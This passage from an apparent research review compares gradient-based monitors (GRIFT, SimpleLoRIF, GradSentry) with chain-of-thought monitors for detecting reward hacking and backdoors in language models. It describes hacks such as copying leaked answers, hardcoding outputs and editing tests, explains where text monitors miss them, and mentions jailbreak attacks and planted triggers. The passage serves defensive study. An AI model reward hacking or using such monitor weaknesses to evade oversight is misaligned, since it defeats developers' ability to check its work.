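The compression adds some noise. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) gives the typical error in a cosine as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a projection to $d$ numbers, which is 0.09 for 128 numbers. The same rule gives 0.03 for GRIFT's 1,024 and 0.01 for the 8,192 that *LESS* uses. If hacks and honest responses differed by only 0.01 or 0.02 in cosine, GRIFT's projection could easily hide the difference.

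Keeping only some entries of the gradient can discard the relevant ones. Nautiyal did this by mistake in an early version of a study that tried to trace a planted behaviour to the rollouts from which the model learned it. The program kept the first 65,536 entries, which covered only about 43 rows of the model's table of tokens. The tokens involved in the planted behaviour were not among them, so the measurements could neither support nor refute any method. The corrected version assigns every entry to one of 65,536 buckets at random, gives it a random sign and adds up the entries in each bucket, so every entry contributes.

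Dividing the vector by its length leaves only its direction, which helps because the length depends on things unrelated to hacking. Xia and colleagues found that when the loss is averaged over tokens, longer responses tend to have smaller gradients. Without the division, their method strongly favoured short examples and chose worse data.

### Two clusters and their labels

GRIFT next sorts the fingerprints into two groups with the K-means algorithm. The algorithm places two provisional centres, assigns each fingerprint to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its fingerprints, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. K-means uses no labels, so it doesn't identify which group contains the hacks.

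To find out which group is honest, GRIFT takes the 16 responses that belong most clearly to each group and gives them to GPT-5.3 with an ordinary CoT monitor prompt that doesn't describe the loophole. GPT-5.3 marks each response as a hack, not a hack or unclear, and GRIFT labels the group with the larger share of non-hacks as honest. GRIFT therefore still depends on a text monitor, but the monitor can be wrong about many responses as long as it correctly identifies the group with fewer hacks.

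That tolerance turned out to be necessary. Wang, Pham and colleagues checked the labels with a counterfactual test, in which they changed the loophole and saw whether the response still succeeded. On coding problems, at five checkpoints, GPT-5.3 classed 94–100% of its sample from the honest group as non-hacks. By the stricter counterfactual test, only 55–59% of the honest group were non-hacks. Part of the gap may be because GPT-5.3 judged only the clearest members of each group. At every checkpoint, on both code and maths, the two methods found the same group to have a lower share of hacks.

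The labelling rule compares the groups only with each other, so it can mislabel responses when nearly all of them are of one type. If a checkpoint produced no hacks, K-means would still split the responses in two, and the group that the judge rated lower would be labelled as hacks. A developer can guard against this by labelling neither group as hacks when both shares are high. At the other extreme, hacks made up 92% of the maths responses by step 20, and only 47% of the group labelled honest passed the counterfactual test.

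Two may also be the wrong number of clusters. Wang, Pham and colleagues plotted the fingerprints for the logic puzzles and saw roughly two clusters at step 10 and three at step 25, by which time detection had become less accurate. But using more clusters does not always help. On maths at step 10, raising the number from two to four lowered the F1 from 0.75 to 0.63.

The final score comes from a response's distances to the two centres. GRIFT's paper is inconsistent here: the prose and the formula disagree on whether a high score means a hack or an honest response. One version with a clear direction is

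$$\text{suspicion} = \frac{d_{\text{honest}}}{d_{\text{honest}} + d_{\text{hack}}}$$

A response at distance 0.9 from the honest centre and 0.6 from the hack centre would score 0.6, and one halfway between them would score 0.5. With any other version of the score, a handful of responses with known labels is enough to check whether a high score indicates hacking or honesty. Once the centres are computed, a developer can score a new response from the same checkpoint without clustering again. A later checkpoint needs its own centres because its weights, and therefore its gradients, are different.

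### Why the fingerprint is not the training update

Reinforcement learning multiplies the gradient of a response's likelihood by an advantage. GRIFT measures the gradient without this multiplier, which *DeepSeekMath* calls the gradient coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given examples, the coefficient is 1 for every example, while in GRPO it depends on the reward. GRIFT's gradient is therefore the one that supervised fine-tuning on the response would produce, regardless of the response's reward.

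The full objective, which *EFRame* (2025) writes out, scores each token by $r_{i,t}A_i$. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. The objective also caps the ratio's effect when it moves too far from 1, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Before the first update on a batch, the two sets of weights are identical, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the cap does nothing. Its derivative is then the derivative of the token's log-probability. Leaving the penalty aside, rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ contributes

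$$\frac{A_i}{G\,|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

to the update, where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response.

In the earlier example of 16 rollouts, one hack passed the tests with an advantage of 3.9, and 15 honest attempts failed with an advantage of −0.26 each. Training multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage, which for the hack is 15 times as large as for each failure and has the opposite sign. GRIFT gives all 16 fingerprints the same length and ignores the sign. If the hack had failed the tests, its fingerprint would have been the same, although training would have made the hack less likely.

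The difference is greatest once nearly every rollout uses the hack. If all 16 rollouts pass by tampering with the tests, their advantages are all zero, but GRIFT can still compute a fingerprint for each rollout and flag all 16. An auditor checking whether the model is hacking would want those flags, but someone looking for the rollouts that taught it to hack also needs the advantages.

### A hint that the model ignores

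Two responses can contain the same text and still have different gradients. A very small model is enough to see why. Suppose it has a single weight matrix $W$ and can give one of two answers. Its input $x$ has two entries. The first is 1 because there is a problem to solve, and the second is 1 only if the prompt contains a hint. The model multiplies $W$ by $x$ to get a score for each answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p$. If the model gives answer $y$, the gradient of the loss is

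$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = (p - e_y)\,x^\top$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of that answer and a 0 in the other. The difference $p - e_y$ is the prediction error. Multiplying it by $x^\top$ gives an outer product, a grid containing every entry of the error times every entry of the input.

The model gives the first answer in all three cases below. In the second, the hint's weights are zero, so the hint has no effect. In the third, the hint adds 2 to the first answer's score.

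| Case | Input | Probability of the answer | Gradient, row by row | Cosine with the first case |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| No hint | (1, 0) | 0.50 | (−0.50, 0), (0.50, 0) | 1.00 |
| Hint present but ignored | (1, 1) | 0.50 | (−0.50, −0.50), (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 |
| Hint present and used | (1, 1) | 0.88 | (−0.12, −0.12), (0.12, 0.12) | 0.71 |

In the first two cases, the model gives the same answer with the same confidence, but the gradient's direction differs by 45 degrees, only because the inputs differ. A gradient monitor could distinguish these cases, unlike a text monitor that reads only the response.

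In the third case, the model relies on the hint. Its gradient is smaller than when it ignored the hint, because it gives the answer a higher probability, but the direction is exactly the same. Normalisation removes the difference in size, so the two fingerprints are identical. In this model, a fingerprint can show that the prompt contained a hint, but not whether the model used it.

In a large model, the gradients from hacks and honest responses have more ways to differ. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the gradient of a layer's weight matrix as a sum of outer products like the one above, one for each token. Each product combines the vector that entered the layer with the error signal that came back from the layers above. In the later layers, the incoming vectors depend on what the earlier layers did with the hint, so copying an answer and working it out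 could produce different products. Experiments would need to draw hacks and honest responses from the same kind of prompt to test whether the products differ, and by enough to survive the compression.

### Measuring similarity to a known hack

GRIFT finds its two groups without any examples of the hack. A developer who already has examples can instead measure how closely a response's gradient matches theirs. The usual tool is TracIn, a 2020 method for estimating how much a training example affected a model's behaviour, which Xia and colleagues derive in a few lines. Training on an example $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\ell$ is the loss. To a first approximation, the loss on some other example $z'$ then changes by

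$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(z';\theta_{\text{old}}) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(z'), \nabla\ell(z)\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If $z'$ is a known hack and the inner product is positive, training on $z$ makes the hack more likely. The TracIn score of $z$ is the sum of these effects over all the steps that used $z$. The method was first used to find mislabelled training data.

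Reinforcement learning complicates the sum, because the model generates its own training data. A rollout from step 10 changes the model and so changes which rollouts appear at step 11, an effect that TracIn does not count. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at one round of training at a time, during which the data stay fixed. Their score for record $z_i$ is

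$$I_i = \sum_j \left\langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}(\theta_j, z_i)\right\rangle$$

where $j$ runs over the steps in the round that used the record and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}$ is the objective of the PPO algorithm. The function $f$ is the behaviour of interest, either the log-probability of a particular action or an estimate of the agent's total reward. Unlike GRIFT's gradient, the PPO gradient includes the advantage. A record that resembles the behaviour counts in its favour if training rewarded it and against it if training punished it.

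Hu and colleagues wanted to understand and improve training rather than catch hacks. They found that the records that most harmed learning tended to have inaccurate advantages, and removing such records improved training. To use the method as a hack monitor, a developer could set $f$ to the log-probability of a known hack. The score would then estimate whether a rollout, given the reward it received, was pushing the model towards that hack.

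The results depend on which example supplies the target gradient. Nautiyal used GRPO to train a small Qwen model to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with the invented token "QZXBT". One target was the gradient of "QZXBT" placed artificially at the start of a reply, and the other was its gradient where the model had actually written it. Across three training runs, the natural target had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.30 with the gradient of the trigger token, while the artificial one ranged from 0.00 to −0.11. A target taken from the wrong context can therefore point slightly away from the behaviour it represents. For reward hacking, this suggests taking examples from real rollouts instead of writing them by hand. Even with a good target, the gradients of whole responses did not reliably identify the rollouts responsible, partly because of confounds such as gradient size.

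Contrasting hacks with honest solutions can help remove what the two have in common. The LessWrong post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes building a hack direction from about 20 programming problems, each with a cheating solution and a clean one. The direction is the model's internal activations for the cheating solution minus those for the clean one, averaged over the problems. The post mentions that gradient updates can be subtracted in the same way. The proposal is meant to control where training stores the hack in the network, not to monitor responses.

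Reddy and colleagues show how to make gradient similarity cheap enough for very large datasets. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, looks for fine-tuning examples that would weaken a model's safety training even though their text looks harmless. It takes advantage of the fact that a layer's gradient is a sum of outer products. SimpleLoRIF shrinks each incoming vector and each error signal to 32 numbers by random projection before multiplying them, so it never has to build the full gradient. The result for each weight matrix is a 32-by-32 grid $M$. It then approximates $M$ by the single outer product $uv^\top$ that fits it best, and stores only $u$ and $v$, which is 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples $a$ and $b$ is

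$$\sum_\ell \left(u_\ell(a)^\top u_\ell(b)\right)\left(v_\ell(a)^\top v_\ell(b)\right)$$

summed over the weight matrices $\ell$. The most similar examples are the ones that SimpleLoRIF recommends removing. Its targets are 43,469 unsafe responses, which it groups into clusters so that each candidate needs comparing only with the cluster centres.

SimpleLoRIF uses only the last four blocks of layers. Reddy and colleagues chose them for speed, because a backward pass starts at the top of the network and can stop after the blocks it needs. Four was the smallest number that kept the quality high. GRIFT's rule doesn't save this time if one of its five layers is near the bottom, since the backward pass then has to go through almost the whole network. SimpleLoRIF's arithmetic isn't specific to unsafe content, so known hacks could serve as targets, but Reddy and colleagues tested it on safety, not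 reward hacking. A hack unlike any of the targets could go unnoticed.

### Scoring one gradient by its spectrum

*GradSentry*, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), looks for backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding fine-tuning examples that teach a model to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. It measures how spread out each gradient is instead of comparing gradients with each other, and it needs neither clusters nor examples of the bad behaviour.

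The method takes the gradient of one example on the model's output layer, the matrix that turns the final vectors into scores for every possible token. To save time, it keeps only the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns. It then computes the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$. Any matrix is a sum of outer products in perpendicular directions, and the singular values give the strength of each one. GradSentry divides them by their total and calculates the entropy:

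$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l}\sigma_l}, \qquad \bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The score $\bar{H}$ is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With four directions instead of 16, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 0.12, and shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example has a spread-out gradient because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the bad response from it.

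GradSentry sets its threshold from the distribution of scores across the dataset. If a smoothed curve of the scores has one peak near 0 and another near 1, it puts the threshold at the lowest point between them. If the curve lacks two clear peaks, it uses 0.7. GradSentry needs only one example to compute a score, which is an advantage over GRIFT when there are few responses or when nearly all of them are of one type.

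On one question-answering dataset with 10% of the examples poisoned, GradSentry found every poisoned example for all four attacks. Its F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.73 imply that it also flagged about 8–10% of the clean ones. Answer length may explain part of this success. Each token contributes one outer product to the gradient, so the gradient of a three-token answer has at most three non-zero singular values. The attacks all added the same long phrase with a malicious link, which raises that limit with or without a trigger.

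Reasoning responses usually run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so this limit would not separate hacks from honest work. The argument about teaching two things at once doesn't obviously apply either, since a model that copies a leaked answer may have less to learn from the response than one that solves the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested the score only on backdoors, so anyone trying it on reward hacks would first have to find out whether hacks have higher or lower entropy than honest responses of the same length.

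## Scoring both monitors on the same responses

The GRIFT paper compares GRIFT with TRACE and a CoT monitor on maths, coding and logic problems. Qwen2.5-3B wrote the responses to the 440 maths and 271 coding problems in the test sets, and Qwen3-4B wrote the responses to the 230 logic problems. For maths and code, the paper uses only problems that a larger 7B Qwen model had solved at least once in four attempts.

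Wang, Joshi and colleagues had already built the maths and coding tasks for TRACE. The maths problems come from BigMath, with the correct answer disguised as a problem number, as in the horse-and-carrots example. The coding problems come from APPS, a set of programming exercises with test cases. A whole program is too long to disguise, so the prompt openly includes a correct solution, with instructions not to use it and to admit cheating if the model does. The logic problems are multiple-choice questions from AR-LSAT, a dataset based on the admission test for American law schools, so a model can guess the answer even though the prompt doesn't reveal it.

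### Deciding which responses are hacks

For maths and code, the labels come from the counterfactual hint test. The model gets the same problem again, but with a wrong answer or program in the hint instead of the right one. If it now fails, its original response counts as a hack.

This test directly checks whether a model depends on a leak, but it labels the first attempt by the result of a second. Two attempts by the same model at the same problem often differ. If a model ignores the leak and solves a problem 70% of the time, a single repeat would count 30% of its honest successes as hacks because the second attempt failed. A wrong hint can also mislead a model that would have solved the problem without one. The test can also miss a hack, when a model copies a leaked program the first time but then notices that the replacement is faulty and writes its own. Repeating the test several times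 per problem would reduce the errors due to chance, but not those caused by the wrong hint.

The logic problems have no hint to change, so GPT-5 read the responses and judged whether the reasoning was sound. Its prompt lists eight requirements, such as using only the stated rules, justifying each conclusion and considering every necessary case. A correct answer counts as a hack if its reasoning breaks any of them. This catches a lucky guess with an invented justification, but also an honest solution that skips a step. A guess followed by a valid argument would count as honest.

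These labels also change what the logic test measures, because GPT-5 assigned them by reading the written reasoning. An implicit hack is supposed to be one that the reasoning doesn't reveal, but a good enough reader could in principle find every hack in this set. The logic scores therefore measure how well each method reproduces GPT-5's labels, not how well it finds exploits that nobody can see in the text.

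### The detection scores

| F1 | GRIFT | TRACE | CoT monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logic | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.40 |
| Code | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.10 |

On logic, GRIFT scored 0.83 early in training and 0.77 by step 25. The code scores for the other two methods match those Wang, Joshi and colleagues found in their own experiments, so the CoT monitor's very low score is not a chance result from one team's run. But both teams used the same 32-billion-parameter monitor and almost the same prompt, so the second result adds little evidence about text monitors in general.

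TRACE was at a disadvantage on logic. The TRACE paper warns that the method is designed for problems where the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer. In the paper's experiments, models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on their written reasoning, probably because they could guess from the options.

The maths experiments also tested whether simpler representations of a response would do the same job. Some clustered text embeddings, vectors that summarise a text's meaning, or hidden states, the model's activations in the five layers that GRIFT uses. Another trained a linear classifier on the hidden states with labelled examples.

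| Maths, F1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRIFT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Clustered hidden states | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Clustered text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Linear classifier on hidden states | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Gradients scored 0.10 to 0.12 higher than hidden states at the first two checkpoints and 0.06 higher at the third. This is fair evidence that the backward pass helps detection, at least for one small model on one kind of leak.

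The classifier's result is harder to believe. K-means with two centres divides the hidden states with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. A linear classifier also uses a flat boundary, with labels to help place it. If k-means scores 0.65, a well-trained linear classifier on the same hidden states should be able to do about as well. The score of 0.49 suggests a problem with the training, such as too few labels, and is weak evidence against activation probes in general.

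Length doesn't explain GRIFT's scores. At step 5, the maths hacks averaged 1,538 characters and the honest responses 1,461, but at step 10 the hacks were shorter, averaging 1,417 characters against 1,496. Word and sentence counts differed just as little, and so did the size of the gradient, which GRIFT discards anyway. These are only averages of a few simple features, so the gradient could still reflect some other difference in style.

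The clustering algorithm mattered less than the choice of representation. At step 10, K-means scored 0.75 and the best alternative scored 0.76, although three other methods scored only 0.57.

### What an F1 of 0.80 means

F1 treats one class as positive, meaning the class that the detector is supposed to find. For a hack monitor, one would expect that to be the hacks. The useless monitor described earlier, which flags every response, has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of hacks, $p$, so

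$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Hacks made up 78.3% of the logic responses by step 30, which gives the useless monitor an F1 score of 0.88. On code, hacks reached 81% of responses at step 300, which gives it 0.90. Both scores are higher than GRIFT's. A monitor that flagged half the responses at random would score about 0.61 on logic and 0.62 on code, roughly the same as TRACE. So if hacks are the positive class, these F1 scores don't show that GRIFT or TRACE beats a rule that doesn't use the response.

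If honest responses are the positive class, the same numbers look excellent. Only 21.7% of logic responses are honest, so a monitor that labeled every response honest would score 0.36, far below GRIFT's 0.80.

GRIFT's paper gives the name "positive cluster" to the group with more honest responses, which points to the second reading. The maths results at step 20 support it. By then 92% of responses were hacks. According to the counterfactual test, 47% of the group that GRIFT labelled honest really was honest, compared with 4.5% of the other group. Out of 1,000 responses, those percentages imply groups of about 82 and 918:

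| | Labelled honest | Labelled hacking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest responses | 39 | 41 |
| Hacks | 43 | 877 |

The F1 would be about 0.95 with hacks as the positive class and 0.48 with honest responses as the positive class. Neither equals the reported 0.16, but the second is very sensitive to the share of hacks and would drop to about 0.18 if hacks made up 95% of the responses instead of 92%.

This reading helps explain why the score collapsed. Honest responses had become so rare that calling every response honest would score 0.15, and all three clustering methods scored close to that. K-means always splits the responses into two groups, and when nearly all of them are hacks, it may separate two styles of hack instead of picking out the few honest responses. The flags were still right about 95% of the time, but hacks were so common that random flags would have been right 92% of the time.

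The code results contradict this reading. Only 55–59% of the group labelled honest passed the counterfactual test, so that was the precision for honest responses. Even with perfect recall, the F1 could be no higher than 0.74, and recall was lower because some honest responses were in the other group. A score of about 0.80 is therefore possible only if hacks are the positive class, or if the score and the cluster figures come from different sets of responses. Until someone checks this in the method's public code, the F1 scores are a poor basis for deciding how well GRIFT works.

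### What the clusters show

The make-up of the two groups is more informative, because it doesn't depend on which class is positive.

| Task and training step | Hacks in the group labelled honest | Hacks in the group labelled hacking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maths, step 5 | 20% | 64% |
| Maths, step 10 | 18% | 66% |
| Maths, step 15 | 25% | 77% |
| Maths, step 20 | 53% | 95.5% |
| Code, steps 75–375 | 41–45% | 90–92% |

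GRIFT clearly detects something related to hacking. At the first three maths checkpoints, responses in the hacking group were at least three times as likely to be hacks as those in the honest group. On code, they were about twice as likely.

The groups are far from clean, however. On maths, 23–36% of the responses that GRIFT flagged at steps 5 to 15 were honest by the counterfactual test. On code, only about 9% of the flagged responses were honest, but more than 40% of those that GRIFT passed were hacks. Someone who used the group labelled honest as a source of good code would be collecting nearly as many hacks as real solutions. (Some of these errors may be faults in the labels, since an honest coder that happens to fail the second attempt also counts as a hack.)

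These percentages are shares of each group, not of all the honest responses, so none of them is a false positive rate. Converting them would require the sizes of the two groups, which GRIFT's cluster results don't include.

GRIFT's false positive rate on code depends heavily on the sizes of the two groups. Suppose it places 200 responses in the hacking group, of which 9%, or 18, are honest. If the other group has 50 responses and 56% of them, or 28, are honest, GRIFT has flagged 18 of 46 honest responses, a false positive rate of 39%. If the other group has 160 responses, about 90 are honest and the rate is 17%. The first case fits the reported 81% share of hacks at step 300 but implies an F1 of 0.90 for finding hacks. The second fits the reported F1 of 0.80 but implies that only 70% of the responses were hacks. At least one of the published figures must therefore describe a different set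 of responses.

The maths figures have a similar problem. The table comparing response lengths lists 69 hacks among 394 responses at step 10, or 18%. The cleaner of GRIFT's two groups also had 18% hacks, but the other had 66%, so the overall share should have been well above 18%. The GRIFT paper reports no false positive rate, and its figures can't be used to calculate one reliably. A developer would have to measure it on responses known to be honest, as for a text monitor.

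The designers also compared GRIFT and TRACE without using F1. They selected maths responses for further training with each method, and 88% of the responses selected with GRIFT passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% of those selected with TRACE.

### How strong was the text monitor?

The CoT monitor was Qwen2.5-72B for maths and logic and Qwen2.5-32B for code. GPT-5.3, a much stronger model, used the same monitor prompt to decide which of GRIFT's two groups was honest, so GRIFT's score includes help from a stronger model than the CoT monitor it was compared with. GRIFT's designers describe their CoT monitor as a representative text-based method, not an upper bound on what prompting can achieve. They add that running GPT-5 as the monitor would have cost much more because it would have had to judge every response. However, GPT-5 had already judged the logic responses to create the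 labels.

GPT-5.3's classifications hint at how a stronger monitor might have done. On code, it was given the 16 most typical responses from each of GRIFT's two groups, and it classed 94–100% of those in the honest group as non-hacks but only 0–16% of those in the hacking group. It nearly reproduced GRIFT's split of these responses from the text alone. If it matched GRIFT's split as closely on the other responses, a CoT monitor built on GPT-5.3 would do about as well as GRIFT on code without calculating any gradients. However, the other responses are less typical of their groups and so are probably harder to tell apart.

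The two monitors agreed less on maths. At steps 5 to 15, GPT-5.3 labelled 33–44% of the clearest members of the hacking group as non-hacks. Some of those responses were honest, so this is not a miss rate, but it suggests that GRIFT has a larger advantage when the leak is a single number than when it is a whole program.

There is some evidence that a bigger monitor would not have helped much. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tried CoT monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on eight maths models that had learned to hack. Larger monitors did better in every setting, but the gain from 14 to 72 billion was small. Stronger hacking models were also harder to catch, because they wrote better reasoning. All the monitors came from the same generation of Qwen models, so we can't use the experiment to predict the effect of switching to a much newer model that reasons before answering.

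How well a monitor does also depends heavily on the type of hack. In another experiment, Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. The model took longer to learn the exploit, and to use the hint it had to work out the sum in its written reasoning, where the 72-billion-parameter monitor could detect it. The same monitor did badly when the prompt stated the answer directly. It also did badly when the checker accepted any negative number, because the model could reason normally and then add a minus sign at the end. GRIFT's tests covered leaked answers and guessing but not faulty checkers of this kind.

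Hacks that leave evidence in the code are among the easier ones to detect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents an environment where they could easily cheat by hardcoding the expected outputs or editing the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Copying a correct solution leaves no such evidence, since the program does what it should. The F1 of 0.10 for copied solutions therefore reflects an older, mid-sized monitor and a hack that is unusually hard to see, and *EvilGenie* shows that we should not expect a score that low on tampered tests.

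Even for copied solutions, the monitor's prompt could be better. It has the monitor decide whether the response solves the problem or exploits "patterns or shortcuts", and doesn't mention leaks. A developer who knows that a prompt contains a solution can show the monitor that solution and ask whether the response copies it. The monitor also had to choose between "hack", "non-hack" and "unclear", with no numerical score, so nobody could lower its threshold to catch more hacks. If hacks are the positive class, an F1 of 0.10 means that it flagged only about one hack in twenty. At such a strict setting, F1 gives almost no information about whether the monitor ranks hacks above honest responses. A fairer test would run GPT-5.3 on every response, ask it for a score, and compare its recall with GRIFT's at the same false positive rate.

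### Gradients against a judge on fine-tuning data

In the other comparison between gradients and a language-model judge, Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to look for fine-tuning data that damages a model's safety training.

Reddy and colleagues did not include a judge in their first experiment. It studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on code with security holes can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and measured how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of the misaligned model's harmful answers. The insecure examples tended to score higher, with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

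The signal depended heavily on which model supplied the gradients. Before the insecure-code training, the AUROC for the same two models was close to chance, at 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. When the targets were harmful answers from the other model's family, the AUROC was 0.832 for the fine-tuned Mistral but only 0.247 for the fine-tuned Qwen, where insecure examples usually scored lower than secure ones. A gradient monitor for reward hacking that was built on one checkpoint might therefore fail on another, or even rank responses in the wrong order.

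The second experiment did include a judge. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% that SimpleLoRIF ranked as most similar to unsafe responses. For comparison, they made two other versions of the dataset, one with a random 20% removed and one without the 20% that a Qwen 3 8B judge rated least safe. They fine-tuned models on each version and attacked them with GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

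| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SimpleLoRIF also gave the lowest success rates against a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. Performance on maths, coding and general knowledge stayed about the same. But gradient filters do not always beat the judge. Under GCG, an older gradient filter run on the same data did better than the judge on two of the four models and worse on the other two.

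The judge was again a weak baseline. It rated each example from 0 to 5 for unsafe content, and a random draw settled ties. It removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of the three maths collections in Tulu 3, and 15.5% of a collection of simple coding tasks. Such data contains hardly anything unsafe, so nearly all of it probably scored 0. The even removal rates suggest that the judge removed every example scoring above 0 and then filled the rest of its quota at random from those scoring 0. If it removed 15.5% of all the examples that scored 0, roughly three-quarters of its removals were random.

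Results for smaller quotas fit this explanation. On the small Llama model, removing 5% of the data gave an attack success rate of 36.3% with the judge and 35.0% with SimpleLoRIF. At 10%, the rates were 35.0% and 33.7%. Both gaps are within the margin of error. The gap was large only at 20%, where the judge's rate rose to 39.0% and SimpleLoRIF's fell further to 30.3%. SimpleLoRIF's best rate was still almost five points lower than the judge's best, so it did find harmful examples that the judge could not.

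This is useful evidence that gradients can detect what training on an example would do to a model when the text looks harmless, but it is only indirect evidence about catching reward hacks. Reddy and colleagues gave SimpleLoRIF tens of thousands of examples of the behaviour to look for, while GRIFT has to detect hacks without any. They also evaluated the filters by the safety of the resulting models, with no label for each removed example, so the filtering experiment provides neither a recall nor a false positive rate. Finally, the judge rated how unsafe the content was, not whether training on it would weaken a model's safety, whereas a CoT monitor for reward hacks is asked directly about reward hacking.

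## Checking that a gradient signal tracks the hack

Hacks can differ from honest responses in ways unrelated to hacking, which statisticians call confounds. For example, hacks may be more predictable or come mostly from one stage of training. Gradients reflect these differences too, so a monitor can score well by detecting one of them and then fail when that difference disappears.

Nautiyal measured several confounds with BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for evaluating gradient methods in reinforcement learning. It tests whether gradients can identify the rollouts that taught a model a behaviour. Deciding whether a response is a hack is a different task, but many of the same confounds could affect both.

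### A planted behaviour with a known cause

As described earlier, Qwen2.5-1.5B learns to answer "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short round of supervised fine-tuning on ten examples introduces the association, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO, each with 16 rollouts in groups of four. During the first 200 steps, the training program makes a random half of the rollouts eligible for an 8-point bonus, which they receive if they contain "QZXBT". The rollouts that receive the bonus are the known cause that a gradient method should find.

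Nautiyal confirmed in a closely matched earlier experiment that the boosted rollouts cause the model to produce the word. Retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference. The main experiment consists of three training runs that differ only in their random seed.

### Gradient size

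The first test used one gradient for each training step. Each method ranked the steps and selected as many rollouts as had received the bonus. The table shows what share of the selected rollouts were correct.

| Selection method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best method that looks for the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random choice from the whole run | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
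| Random choice from the early steps that changed the model | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

Ranking by size reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance without using any information about "QZXBT", and it beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. Even a random choice from the early steps would have done better than any of the gradient methods. These methods showed roughly when the model was learning, but not which rollouts it learned the word from. All 16 rollouts in a step shared one gradient, so the methods could hardly have distinguished between them.

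Gradient size worked because of how GRPO normalises rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are right and the rest are wrong, the group's contribution to the first update is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong rollouts. In a group of four, the factor in front is 0.43 if one or three are right, 0.5 if two are, and 0 if all four agree. The same holds for any two reward values, so a bonus of 8 points has the same effect as a bonus of 1 if nothing else separates the rollouts. The size of a step's gradient therefore depends largely on how many of its groups had mixed rewards. The bonus created mixed groups, which made the gradients larger in the steps that contained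 the boosted rollouts.

In ordinary supervised training, the examples that cause a behavior can be hard to identify because their gradients are small. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. These zeros caused the classifiers to label other zeros as airplanes, but the standard methods failed to rank them as influential because the classifiers had learned them so well that their gradients were tiny. Dividing each gradient by its length improved the ranking score by up to 25 times.

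That correction made no difference in BehaviorTrace's step test, where the results with and without it were identical to three decimal places. One likely reason is that a zero gradient has no direction, so normalising cannot remove the contrast between steps that changed the model and steps that did not.

### Fluency and format

Nautiyal next sampled new responses from the model after 100 steps and computed a separate gradient for each one. By then 82–93% of responses contained "QZXBT". Each AUROC here compares responses with and without the word from the same group.

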